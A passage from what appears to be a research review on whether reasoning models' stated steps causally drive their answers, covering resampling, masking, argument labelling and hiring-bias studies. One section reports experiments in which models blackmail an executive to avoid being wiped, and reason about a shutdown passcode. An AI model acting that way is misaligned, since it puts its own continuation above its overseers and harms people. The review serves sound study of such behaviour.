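The equation also adds the effects of separate units, which doesn't work for linked or convergent premises. If two linked premises are each necessary, deleting either one causes the full drop, so the equation wrongly predicts twice that drop when both are deleted. If two convergent premises are each sufficient, deleting only one causes no drop, so the equation wrongly predicts no drop when both are deleted. Wei and colleagues tested a version that also deletes random pairs, but its equation still had no term for combinations of units. They acknowledge that linear equations are limited and say other forms are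 possible.

AttriCoT was evaluated by deleting the units it ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of later text fell. The tests covered four reasoning models and five sets of mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored between 3% and 19% higher than the better of two versions of Bogdan and colleagues' sentence-to-sentence method, depending on the model. This comparison favours AttriCoT, because the evaluation measures the same kind of drop that AttriCoT uses to rank the units. The comparison with language models that read the trace and ranked the units by importance is more informative. For one of the reasoning models, the best of these rankings scored 136 and AttriCoT scored 231.

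AttriCoT also takes far less compute than resampling. It processes the text once per unit, whereas resampling a 144-sentence trace can take more than 14,000 continuations. Because AttriCoT covers the question as well as the trace, it can compare a premise in the trace with its source sentence in the question. Wei and colleagues found that the question strongly influenced the first steps, then had less influence, and then had more again in the middle or later part of the trace. They suggest that models return to the question to check an answer, but have not yet tested this.

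Another way to avoid leaving a gap in the text is to change the model's internal representation of a step. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) reports such a test on questions that require a chain of lookups among invented facts. The researchers ran the model on a version with one fact changed and copied its internal activity at the corresponding step into the original run. They counted the step as causal if the model then gave the answer that followed from the changed fact. As a control, they copied the same activity into a random position outside the step. The effect was largest in the early and middle layers and disappeared by layer 20 of 36 in the larger of two models. A switch to the predicted answer is stronger evidence that the step's content affects the answer than a change to any other answer would be. But the test requires questions where someone can work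 out in advance what the answer should become.

### Replacing a term in a premise

In formal logic, researchers can compare support with dependence directly, because they know from the correct proof which premises each step needs. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) used 50 synthetic problems built from invented words, with four to seven premises each. A typical step is "Since bonkuses are bunkuses and Stella is a bonkus, Stella is a bunkus."

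To test a premise, Nakamura replaces its main term with a new word and runs GPT-4o again from the start. If "bunkus" becomes "zqbunkus" throughout the question, a model that uses the premise "bonkuses are bunkuses" should conclude that Stella is a zqbunkus. A program reduces each step's conclusion to a standard form and checks whether it has changed. As a control, Nakamura also rewords the premise without changing its meaning, for example from "All X are Y" to "Every X is a Y". If the rewording changes the conclusion too, the test does not count as evidence that the conclusion depends on the premise.

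The test identified the dependencies in the correct proofs with an F1 of 0.806. A baseline that only checks whether repeated runs agree had an F1 of 0.343, mainly because it cannot identify which premises matter. Comparing the text of the steps did nearly as well as the full method, with an F1 of 0.787. Of 39 false alarms, 36 came from random variation in GPT-4o's output. F1 falls to 0.703 if the steps the program could not parse and other unscored cases count as failures.

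All 33 dependencies that the test missed involved premises that introduce an individual, such as "Stella is a bonkus". If "bonkus" becomes "zqbonkus" everywhere, the two premises still imply that Stella is a bunkus. The conclusion doesn't change, so the test misses the step's dependence on the premise. When Nakamura leaves out premises of this kind, the test finds every remaining dependency and F1 rises to 0.885.

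Nakamura also reports that 33 of the 50 correctly solved problems contain a step that is insensitive to a premise in its proof, and calls this "right answer, wrong reasoning". In all 33, the premise introduces an individual, which Nakamura describes as a documented blind spot of the test. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the count is 49 out of 50. These figures are not good evidence that either model reasoned wrongly.

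Replacing the term in only one premise catches some of the missed dependencies, because "Stella is a zqbonkus" no longer connects to "bonkuses are bunkuses". Using both kinds of replacement roughly halves the share of dependencies the test misses. But replacing the term in one place changes every later step, which produces more false alarms. A filter that ignores a changed step if the step before it also changed gives the best overall result, an F1 of 0.819.

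The care-home argument lacks the features that make this test work. It has no agreed proof, and a program cannot easily reduce its conclusions to a standard form. A researcher also could not replace "flu" with an invented word, because the argument relies on what the model knows about flu. The control would be easier to apply, since a researcher could reverse a premise in one run, reword it in another, and check that only the reversal changes the recommendation.

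### Edits the model would not have written

Handwritten sentences may have little effect because they don't fit the trace. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if not. They compared both kinds of edit in two scenarios. In the email-assistant scenario, the model may resort to blackmail, and in the other it may expose private information as a whistleblower.

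The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage the model from blackmail or whistleblowing, such as expressions of doubt, ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from other traces by the same or a different model. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers let the model continue many times from the chosen point and kept continuations that began with the intended idea. Off-policy sentences mostly had inconsistent, near-zero effects on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. On-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some types eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen points in the trace.

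The off-policy sentences did often affect what the model wrote next. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan immediately after 65% of handwritten sentences and 67% of on-policy ones. It ignored 25% of the handwritten sentences and 11% of the on-policy ones. The final decisions differed much more than the rates of immediate plan changes, so the model probably often returned to its earlier plan after an off-policy edit.

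On-policy sentences may have had more effect partly because they can be more specific, not only because they are more plausible. In one trace, the assistant wondered whether someone else might have the passcode needed to shut it down. After the on-policy sentence "However, that's speculative", the assistant turned to writing to the board about business risks. After a handwritten sentence in a similar place, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", it kept discussing the passcode. The first sentence expresses doubt about a particular premise, while the second is more general. To measure the effect of plausibility alone, an experiment would need to match the sentences for content.

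The advantage also varies by subject. On mathematics problems, the model ignored 32% of on-policy sentences but 9% of handwritten ones. Handwritten sentences also changed its plan more often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

On-policy editing limits a researcher to testing steps the model generates itself. To insert "Nobody has checked whether any staff are still unvaccinated" into the care-home trace, the researcher would have to resample until the model generated a sentence expressing that doubt. If it never does, only an off-policy edit can show how the model would respond, and a small effect from that edit would be hard to interpret.

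### Ideas that return

Removing a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model can write something similar later. Macar and colleagues therefore repeat the resampling. They resample from the sentence and search the new continuation for one with a similar meaning. If they find one, they resample from that point, and so on until the idea stays away. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's resilience. They then calculate importance from runs in which neither the replacement T₁ nor any later sentence T₂, T₃ and so on resembles the original:

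importance⁺⁺(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | every T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

The experiment started from 20 traces that ended in blackmail for each of four reasoning models. Removing each sentence only once made all types of sentence seem about equally important. When the idea was also kept out of the rest of the trace, sentences that set out a plan had more effect than most others, while statements about the model's own survival had almost none. The survival statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds of removal in all four models. Inserting them made little difference either, whether they were on-policy or off-policy.

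The high scores for plans come partly from the method. If no later sentence can resemble "The plan is to send an email to Kyle threatening to expose his affair", the model can hardly write that email. The result shows that the plan led to the blackmail, but not which reasons led the model to it.

The low scores for survival are harder to dismiss, but they apply only to written statements. The model still reads in the emails that the company will wipe it at 5 pm, which could influence its decision even if the trace never mentions survival. To test this, a researcher would have to change the emails. Macar and colleagues argue that in a scenario this complicated, a model generally has to write down the goals it relies on, so what it writes should be informative. That argument weakens as models improve at reasoning without a trace.

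### Influence spread over many sentences

Some influences on a trace do not appear in any of its sentences. For the experiment with a professor's hint, Macar and colleagues chose 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to choose the suggested wrong answer. They pasted in one trace per question, a sentence at a time, and ran the model 100 times without the hint at each stage.

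The rate of wrong answers usually rose gradually from sentence to sentence. The model did not immediately reject the biased steps, even though it had not seen the hint. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Across all their traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

A researcher who resampled one sentence at a time could find that no single sentence mattered much and conclude that nothing had biased the trace. However, the comparison lacks traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. These would show how much of the gradual rise is specific to hidden influence, since any trace that argues for a wrong answer should make that answer more likely as the model receives more of it. The researchers also selected questions where the hint worked, and they cite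 earlier evidence that such hints usually fail to change the answer.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem but keeps the whole response fixed. It adds something to the prompt, such as a suggestion, and measures how the model's prediction of each next word in the response changes. This avoids the random differences between sampled responses and helps locate where a suggestion affects the reasoning, even if the response never mentions it. For example, if a suggestion makes the model less likely to reconsider, the probability of "Wait" should fall at particular points in the response.

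### Sentences without argument roles

Most of these studies divide traces into sentences or paragraphs without recording which are premises, objections or conclusions. Bogdan and colleagues sort sentences by function, such as planning, recalling a fact or checking a result. Macar and colleagues use similar categories for the blackmail scenario and add others, such as identifying leverage over someone. A recalled fact could be a reason for the conclusion, a reason against it or a reply to an objection, so one cannot tell from an average over all recalled facts whether the model responds to objections. Wei and colleagues use units that can contain a whole argument, especially in long traces, where they merge neighbouring paragraphs to keep the number of steps to 100. Nakamura's study identifies premises and conclusions, but only because each problem comes with a proof.

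Knowing the role each part of a trace plays in the argument would change which experiments are worth running. The sentence "Staff may refuse treatment, but they can work elsewhere" contains an objection and a reply, and resampling the whole sentence replaces both. A researcher could instead keep "Staff may refuse treatment, but" and resample from there. The reply might be that residents' lives matter more in some runs, and that few staff would refuse in others. In a separate set of runs, the researcher could keep the objection and remove any reply. If the model recommends the mandate after every reply but not when the objection goes unanswered, its recommendation depends on having some reply, but not on the claim that staff can work elsewhere.

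## Labelled model traces, and whether the labels match causal influence

Several research teams have labelled each sentence in a trace with its role and the earlier sentences it rests on. Two have also compared these labels with measurements of what affects the model.

### Labels for plans, doubts and corrections

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) turn a trace into a diagram of sentences and clauses. They found that the labels Stab and Gurevych used for student essays miss much of what a reasoning model writes. Unlike an essay, which presents a finished argument, a trace also contains plans, doubts and statements that the model later withdraws. The table applies their labels to an invented passage about the care-home mandate.

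| Unit | Label | Link |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vaccinated staff pass on less flu. | Fact | None |
| 2. So a mandate would save many lives. | Reasoning | *infer*, from 1 |
| 3. Let me double-check that. | Planning | *verify*, from 2 |
| 4. Actually, it would save only a few, because most staff are vaccinated already. | Reasoning | *execute*, from 3; *attack*, from 2 |
| 5. I'm not certain about that. | Reflection | *uncertain*, from 4 |

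No essay label fits unit 3 or unit 5. Under an essay scheme, unit 2 would also count as one of the writer's claims, although the model retracts it in unit 4.

There are eight labels for units. Besides fact, reasoning, planning and reflection, they are restatement, assumption, example and conclusion (an answer to the question, whether final or provisional). The 14 labels for links fall into four groups:

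| What the link records | Labels |
|---|---|
| How a unit follows from earlier ones | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify |
| What leads to a plan | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack |
| How a reflection rates an earlier unit | positive, negative, uncertain |
| Whether two statements agree | support, attack |

Some of these names mean something different in argumentation theory. An *infer* link joins a premise to a conclusion. A *support* link joins two units that independently arrive at the same statement, such as two calculations with the same result. An *attack* link joins a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it.

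The diagrams also differ in shape. In the essay scheme, premises lead up to a single main claim. Lee and colleagues let one unit feed several later ones, and every link runs from an earlier unit to a later one. This suits a calculation but is awkward for a trace in which the recommendation of the mandate comes before the reasons for it, since no link can run from a reason back to an earlier recommendation.

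Objections are a bigger problem for open questions. "Staff may refuse treatment" counts against the mandate, but it does not contradict "The city should adopt the mandate", so it is not an attack in this scheme, and it is not a premise for the recommendation either. None of the 14 links represents a reason the writer accepts but considers outweighed, and none distinguishes linked from convergent premises.

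### Good agreement on mathematics, no measurement on debates

Four of the researchers labelled 31 traces of mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, with two people labelling each trace independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.885 for the units and 0.919 for the links, far above the 0.58 that Stahl and colleagues found for relations in school essays.

Agreement was easier because one of the researchers had already divided the traces into units, so the annotators could not disagree about boundaries, and because the annotators had designed the labels themselves. In mathematics, it is also often easy to see what a step relies on, such as where the numbers in "18 + 32 = 50" came from. The most common disagreement was over whether a unit was reasoning or something else. For example, when a sentence proposed using the midpoint formula, one annotator labelled it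 as reasoning and another as planning.

On the same traces, divided into the same units, the best language models reached an F1 of 0.865 for units and 0.646 for links. Lee and colleagues also report the models' agreement with the human labels as an alpha of 0.82 for units and 0.68 for links, which can be compared directly with the agreement between people. The models agreed with the human labels almost as closely as a second person did on units, but much less closely on links.

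The researchers then used Google's Gemini models to label 1,260 traces, which five models had written on 30 competition mathematics problems, 198 science questions and 24 debatable statements such as "We should prohibit flag burning". None of the 31 traces that two people labelled was about a debate. One person reviewed only ten of the 120 debate traces, along with ten each from mathematics and science. This reviewer corrected Gemini's labels but did not change how the traces were divided into units.

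Gemini's F1 against those corrections was 0.909 for units and 0.869 for links. Both scores pool all 30 traces, with no separate result for debates. Lee and colleagues expect that labelling from scratch would have produced lower scores, because a reviewer tends to accept any label that looks reasonable. It is still unknown whether two people would draw the same diagram of a debate trace, but the studies of essays, editorials and web comments suggest that people would agree less on debates than on mathematics.

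The debate traces are also structured differently from the mathematics traces, where one inference typically leads to another. In debates, one plan often leads to the next, because the model announces a point, makes it and moves on. These points may be several independent reasons or several parts of one reason, and the labels don't distinguish between the two.

### Why premises are easier to find in mathematics

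*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to check it. The researchers asked language models to find these premises in solutions to four collections of mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 70B found at least 96% of them in every collection, and GPT-4o found between 90% and 94%. Both models also marked some steps that were not premises, so precision was lower, at 69% to 86%. The researchers care more about recall, the share of premises found, because an extra premise does little harm, while a missing one can make a step impossible to check.

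Another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, produced the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with the premises in four. GPT-4o's accuracy at judging each step of school mathematics solutions rose from 69% to 80% when it used only the premises it had identified.

Lee and colleagues use the same definition of a premise, but it doesn't work well for convergent reasons. Suppose that saving lives and reducing sick leave would each be enough to justify the care-home mandate. There are then two smallest sets, each containing one benefit, so an annotator who followed the definition strictly would have to leave out a reason that the trace gives.

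Claims about logic puzzles are even easier to check, because a program can compare each one with the puzzle. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) do this with claims they extract from traces about grid puzzles such as Sudoku, but they still rely on a language model to decide which claims follow from which.

### Toulmin's parts in model traces

In *TRACE*, Kim and Yang (2026) label sentences with Toulmin's six parts of an argument. They add two labels based on the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people oversee their own thinking. *Monitoring* covers remarks such as "Wait, I need to be more careful", and *evaluation* covers judgments about whether the reasoning is right. A sentence can have several labels or none. The labels aren't linked, so they form a sequence instead of a diagram.

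Kim and Yang trained a small classifier on about 100,000 sentences labelled by GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. To test it, three researchers labelled another 400 sentences. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.672), and the classifier's average F1 against their labels was 0.666. It did best on qualifiers (F1 0.821), because words such as "probably" make them easy to identify, and worst on warrants (0.547).

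The figure for warrants is weak evidence about how well unstated rules can be found, because the classifier labels only sentences that the model wrote. Kim and Yang also use the term more loosely than Toulmin did. They count any reasoning that connects evidence to a claim as a warrant, and they count definitions, theorems and principles as backing. A general rule such as "a city should protect people in its care" would probably be labelled backing, whereas Toulmin would call the rule a warrant and whatever justifies it backing.

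They then turn the labels into a score for the whole trace:

score = 0.7*V* + 0.3*C*

*V* measures how well each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations, averaged over the trace. Claim, evidence, warrant, backing and evaluation are all approved on their own, but qualifier, rebuttal and monitoring are not. *C* depends on how one sentence leads to the next. Some transitions count as good, such as evidence followed by a claim, some count as bad, such as one qualifier after another, and the rest are neutral:

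*C* = ½ × [(good − bad) / all transitions + 1]

The six sentences of the original care-home trace could be labelled evidence, evidence, claim, evidence, rebuttal, claim. Five of the six have an approved label, so *V* is 5/6, or about 0.83. Two of the five transitions are good and none is bad, so *C* is 0.70. The score is 0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.70 ≈ 0.79.

Deleting the sentence about staff who refuse treatment raises *V* to 1 and *C* to 0.75, which gives a score of about 0.93. The trace therefore scores higher when it omits the objection, although most readers would consider that omission a fault on a question with reasons on both sides.

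### A correlation of 0.74 with accuracy

Kim and Yang calculated the score for seven models on 39 benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, science and professional knowledge. Across the 273 combinations of model and benchmark, the average score of the traces had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy. Trace length had a correlation of −0.15 with accuracy.

This correlation does not show that the labelled parts produced the right answers. A hard benchmark lowers accuracy, and it probably also makes models hesitate, which lowers the score. Accuracy and the score would then be correlated even if no labelled sentence had affected any answer. The results for individual models fit this explanation, because the correlation is higher, between 0.78 and 0.91, within one model, where only the benchmark varies.

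The relationship can disappear within a single benchmark. On two years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 32% correctly and DeepSeek-R1 answered 92%, but their average scores were almost identical, at 0.582 and 0.581. In all six subject areas, traces with right answers scored higher than those with wrong answers, but the differences were between 0.038 and 0.071, and each area still combined easier and harder benchmarks.

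The correlation also makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Kim and Yang tried many ways of classifying transitions as good or bad and kept the one that correlated best with accuracy. They report cases where the score fails. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's well-organised explanation of how oxygen reacts in acid scored 0.86 but reached the wrong answer because of one false premise. A hesitant trace by a smaller OpenAI model scored 0.42 but reached the right psychiatric diagnosis.

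One of their experiments comes closer to a causal test. They trained a small model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers and longer traces, and it answered 77.9% of new problems correctly. When they added the score to the reward, this rose to 84.7%. The added reward probably helped, but training changes everything the model writes, so we can't tell from the gain which parts of a trace an answer depends on. When they rewarded only the score and length, the model learned to write well-structured reasoning that was irrelevant to the facts.

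The score has worked less well on text without a right answer. When Kim and Yang had GPT-4.1 choose between pairs of responses, it preferred the one with the higher-scoring trace 64% of the time in mathematics and exactly half the time in creative writing.

### Errors with no path to the answer

Lee and colleagues label links as well as units, so they could check whether each mistake in a trace was connected to the final answer. They had a language model judge whether each reasoning step in the mathematics and science traces was valid, then followed the links from the invalid steps. In the three reasoning models, 79.6% of the invalid steps had no path to the final answer, 6.0% had a path to a correct answer, and 14.4% had a path to a wrong one.

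The 79.6% is an average of six results, one for each model on each benchmark, which range from 64% to 89%. Counting every error equally would give about 83%. Some of the errors may not be real, since a manual check of 153 found that 61% were clearly errors, 19% were partly wrong and 20% were not errors. Missing links are a smaller concern, since an inspection of 30 errors with no path to the answer found a missing link in only three cases. Most of the others were part of approaches the model had dropped or were mistakes it had corrected.

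This finding describes the written argument. Nobody removed the errors to see whether the answers changed, and an error can affect an answer without being a premise for it. In the invented passage about the mandate, unit 2 overstates the number of lives saved and unit 4 corrects it. A later recommendation would use unit 4 as a premise. But without the exaggerated claim, the model might never have considered how many staff were already vaccinated.

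A step with a path to the answer may also have no effect on it. Almost a third of the errors connected to an answer still led to a correct answer. The model may not have used the faulty step, or the error may have been too small to matter. On multiple-choice science questions, the model may also have come close enough to pick the right option anyway.

### Masking and the written links

Lee and colleagues compared written links with causal ones by repeating Bogdan and colleagues' attention-masking analysis on two models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. If a model relies on the premises given in its text, the pairs of steps with large masking effects should be the pairs with written links.

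The masking scores identified the labelled links better than chance, but no better than a rule that links each step to the few steps just before it, regardless of content. This was true of both models on both mathematics and science.

The simple rule is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because most links connect nearby steps. For example, "Let me double-check that" usually comes right after the step to be checked. A measure that scores nearby steps higher will therefore match many of the links, and Lee and colleagues conclude that distance accounts for most of the match.

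They also inspected 30 pairs of steps that had some of the largest masking effects but no link in the diagram. The labels were wrong in seven pairs, and in the other 23 the steps were either unrelated or connected only through other steps. An indirect connection is weak evidence of a mismatch between the labels and causal influence. In the care-home trace, "Vaccinated staff pass on less flu" leads to the recommendation only through "So a mandate would save lives", but a model writing the recommendation could still draw on both sentences.

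### A closer match in arithmetic

In *KisMATH*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) report that their diagrams reflect how models behave. Their method links only mathematical expressions, not words. It works backwards from the answer to the numbers in the question, linking each expression to any earlier one that is identical or shares a part with it. In a problem about dumplings, the answer 50 links to "18 + 32 = 50", which links to "6 × 3 = 18" and "8 × 4 = 32".

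They applied the method to 1,671 correct solutions by OpenAI's o3, then had 15 other models read them. Masking all the expressions in a diagram made every model's prediction of the answer much less certain. Expressions along a path from question to answer also tended to be more predictable to the models than random pieces of text from the rest of the solution.

Neither result is strong evidence that the models follow the paths. The last expression before the answer always contains the answer, because the method selects it for containing the answer. Masking "18 + 32 = 50" hides the 50 that the model is about to repeat, so its uncertainty would rise even if it had not used the earlier steps. The comparison with random text is also weak evidence, because the number after "18 + 32 =" is almost fixed, while many different words could begin the next sentence.

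In a more informative experiment, Saha and colleagues compared masking the expressions with masking everything else. The table shows how often each changed the answer, averaged over the 15 models.

| Problems | Expressions masked | Everything else masked |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 70.9% | 10.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 37.7% | 29.3% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 32.1% | 30.1% |

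In school arithmetic, the expressions clearly matter more than the words. In harder problems the difference nearly disappears, and for most individual models it is not statistically significant. Saha and colleagues suggest that the numbers are enough in school problems because these follow a familiar pattern, whereas in harder problems the words state some of the deductions and show how the expressions are related. The care-home trace consists entirely of words, and Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly apply to commonsense reasoning, or even to geometry.

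The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different things.

| | Lee and colleagues | Saha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The models' own traces | Solutions written by o3 |
| Basis for links | Meaning, as judged by Gemini | Matching expressions |
| What they masked | One step at a time | Many expressions at once |
| What they measured | Changes in each later step | Uncertainty about the answer |

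A model could depend heavily on its reasoning trace as a whole, as Saha and colleagues found, even if masking one step at a time doesn't identify the links between steps.

### Whether the labels, the measure or the model is at fault

Mistakes in the labels could explain the poor match between written and causal links, but they do not readily explain why masking failed to beat the rule that picks the nearest steps. Gemini labelled the links, and many were probably wrong, since its F1 against human annotators was 0.646. However, wrong links should lower the score of the nearest-steps rule as well as that of masking.

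Labelling rules may cause more of the disagreement between labels and measured influence than labelling mistakes do. When a premise appears several times in a trace, Lee and colleagues draw the link from its first appearance. Suppose a model writes early in a trace that vaccinated staff pass on less flu, and repeats this just before concluding that a mandate would save lives. The diagram links the early sentence to the conclusion. Masking that sentence has little effect because the model can still read the repetition, so the label and the measurement disagree even though both are correct.

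The comparison also combines all 14 kinds of link. There is no obvious reason why a doubt about an earlier step should depend on that step the way a conclusion depends on a premise. Lee and colleagues report one result for each model and benchmark, so it is unclear whether *infer* links alone would match better.

The case against the causal measure is stronger. Masking registers any change in the predicted words, including changes unrelated to reasons. If a trace has the headings "Option 1" and "Option 2", hiding them would probably make "Option 3" harder to predict, though neither is a premise for it. Masking also agreed only weakly with Bogdan and colleagues' own resampling method, so a poor match with the labels is not surprising.

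Other methods have matched written structure better on simple problems. Nakamura's term-replacement test recovered most of the dependencies in synthetic proofs. Lee and colleagues cite work by Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026), who trained a program to recover each step's premises from a model's internal activity on artificial logic problems. This suggests that the model represents those relations, but not that it uses them to reach its answer.

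The remaining possibility is that the labels and the measure are both sound, but the model does not reason the way its text suggests. Lee and colleagues lean towards this view, describing the mismatch as a gap between internal processing and surface meaning. They propose their diagrams as a standard for more faithful models to meet. They may be right, since a model that settles on an answer early can still write out premises for it. But their experiment can't distinguish such a model from one that uses its premises in ways masking doesn't detect.

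A more selective experiment could use only the *infer* links on which two people agreed in the 31 hand-labelled traces. For each link, researchers would mask every copy of the premise at once and compare the effect with that of masking an unrelated step at the same distance. They would then repeat the comparison using resampling instead of masking. If premises had no more effect than unrelated steps by either method, the model would be the most likely explanation for the mismatch between labels and causal influence. If the two methods gave different answers, researchers would need to improve the measures before drawing conclusions about the model. Before running the same experiment on debate traces, two people would need to label them independently, with a way to mark objections.

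## Interventions on legal, hiring and moral judgments

Few researchers have changed a model's reasoning on a question of judgment to see how this affects the answer. Most work on such questions either classifies what the model wrote or changes the facts of the case but not the reasoning. The experiments that do change the reasoning are mostly small, and the one on legal verdicts was a training exercise.

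### Legal verdicts

In 2026, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz spent five days applying the methods of Bogdan and colleagues to criminal cases, as their final project for the ARENA training programme. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote 92 cases. In one, police find 47 grams of cocaine in Steven Brooks's apartment, along with what prosecutors call distribution paraphernalia. The law presumes that anyone with more than 28 grams meant to sell it, but the defendant can rebut this. Brooks says that he takes 3 to 4 grams a day and bought in bulk for a discount.

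Resampling reveals little when a model always gives the same verdict, so the researchers ran each case ten times and focused on the 18 cases in which each verdict came up at least three times. This filter is rough with only ten runs, because a case in which the model convicts 85% of the time still has about an 18% chance of passing.

JeaniceK and colleagues resampled sentences from the traces of a 70-billion-parameter model. The sentences that most influenced the verdict generally recalled facts, whereas on mathematics problems they had been plans and expressions of uncertainty. They suggest that mathematics requires a plan and a sequence of steps, while the model must combine many facts to reach a verdict. That would fit the idea that reasons on open questions count separately for or against a conclusion.

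How often each type of sentence appears could also explain part of the difference. The model spent much of its reasoning recalling facts, so many of the most influential sentences would be recalled facts even if every type had the same influence. Comparing the average effect of each type would avoid this problem.

The model also kept repeating the facts. When the researchers deleted a sentence from the indictment, the sentences that restated it in the trace changed most. Deleting one copy of a fact leaves the others, so this experiment could not show how the model used the fact to reach its verdict. The researchers say they would have needed to remove every copy at once, but ran out of time.

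Other measures gave different results from resampling. The attention a sentence received correlated only weakly with its influence (r = 0.23). The researchers saw little overlap between the sentences that scored highly on different measures, but they judged this by eye from a few examples. They resampled with the 70-billion-parameter model and deleted sentences with an 8-billion-parameter one, so the results of those two methods may differ because the models reasoned differently.

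The early-answering test gave a suggestive result in the Brooks case. The researchers inserted "VERDICT:" after each sentence and recorded which way the 8-billion-parameter model leaned. It leaned sharply towards guilty after a sentence about the quantity and the paraphernalia. It moved back to neutral after the next sentence, which gave Brooks's explanation that he used the scale for his diet and the bags for food.

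That explanation is an undercutter. It accepts that Brooks owned a scale and bags but denies that they indicate dealing. We would expect a reasoner who treated it that way to return to neutral rather than swing towards innocent. But this is one trace, and the researchers measured the model's leaning without changing the explanation, so the result doesn't show whether the explanation's content mattered. An equally long but irrelevant remark might have had the same effect.

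### Hiring decisions

Resampling one sentence 100 times shows how much it mattered in one trace. On an open question, the same consideration may appear early in one trace and late in another, in different words, or not at all, so the result for one occurrence is a poor guide to how much the consideration generally matters. Macar and colleagues therefore grouped sentences from many traces by meaning and estimated each group's average effect.

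Researchers asked Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. Only the candidate's name changed between versions of each résumé, and it suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. They chose eight prompts on which the model's answers varied (it said yes 46% of the time on average) and collected 500 reasoning traces for each version. They then replaced names and pronouns in the traces with neutral words and sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 groups.

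They then let the model continue once from every sentence in every trace. A group's effect is the average, over all its sentences, of

P(yes, given the trace up to and including the sentence) − P(yes, given the trace up to just before it)

With one run from just before a sentence and one from just after it, the measured difference can only be −1, 0 or 1. That is nearly useless for a single sentence, but the average over a large group can still be informative. Suppose that 1,000 sentences call the candidate too senior. If the model recommends an interview in 430 of the runs that start just before these sentences and 400 of those that start just after, the group's effect is −3 percentage points. The method spreads computation over many traces and, unlike KL divergence, shows the direction of the effect.

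For each résumé, Macar and colleagues list the five groups that most encouraged an interview and the five that most discouraged one. The table gives examples.

| Typical sentence | Effect on the chance of an interview | Résumés that list it |
|---|---|---|
| "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" | +1.2 to +7.5 points | 8 |
| "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" | −5.9 | 1 |
| "So maybe he's too senior" | −2.7 | 1 |
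| "So maybe he's overqualified" | +1.0 to +1.3 | 4 |
| "The candidate is John Smith" | −2.6 to +1.5 | 5 |
| "Okay, let's see" | −1.6 to +2.0 | 3 |

The sentence in the first row pushed the model toward an interview for all eight résumés, although it contains no information about the candidate. Macar and colleagues explain that it reminds the model that the decision is only about an interview, so the standard can be lower than for a job offer. In Toulmin's terms, the sentence concerns the warrant, because it changes how much evidence a yes requires. An analyst who looked only for facts about the candidate would leave it out of the diagram.

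The last two rows suggest how noisy the estimates are. "Okay, let's see" should not affect a hiring decision, yet its estimated effect is as large as those of many sentences about experience and skills, and its sign varies. Effects of one or two points are therefore weak evidence that a sentence influenced the decision.

This also weakens Macar and colleagues' claim that sentences describing the candidate as overqualified strongly discouraged an interview. "So maybe he's too senior" fits the claim, but "So maybe he's overqualified" had a slightly positive effect for four résumés. That effect may be noise, or the model may already have been about to reject the candidate, so that "maybe" was milder than what it would otherwise have written.

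The grouping also distinguishes sentences that influence the decision from sentences that only correlate with it. Of the traces that contain "Therefore, the answer is no", 99% end in a rejection, but the sentence itself has almost no effect because the earlier reasoning has already determined the decision.

### How a name affected the reasons

Models almost never mention a candidate's ethnicity or gender when they explain a hiring decision, so a reader can't find this kind of bias by looking for such mentions. Macar and colleagues compared the sentences a model wrote for a candidate with a Black woman's name with those it wrote for one with a White man's name. Sentences that encouraged an interview tended to appear somewhat more often for the Black woman (r = 0.25), which matches the direction of bias found in earlier work. The name seems to have influenced the decision by changing which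 considerations the model raised.

A correlation of 0.25 is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation between groups. The researchers also report a regression in which the presence or absence of particular groups of sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between the two names, averaged over the eight résumés. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight.

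The 77.5% comes from a regression rather than resampling, and it may overstate how much of the bias worked through the stated reasons. A regression would also attribute some of the bias to a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no", which reveals the decision without causing it. The researchers could run a better test, based on their experiment with a professor's hint, by pasting a trace written for one name under the same résumé with the other name and measuring how much of the bias transfers with the trace.

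### Moral dilemmas

Much of the research on moral dilemmas only describes the reasoning. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models the same dilemmas in six languages and found that their judgments differed considerably between languages. The best-performing model's reasoning was mainly utilitarian (concerned with producing the best overall consequences) in every language except Hindi. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted models' explanations by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development and found that the stage did not determine the action a model recommended, which depended mostly on the dilemma.

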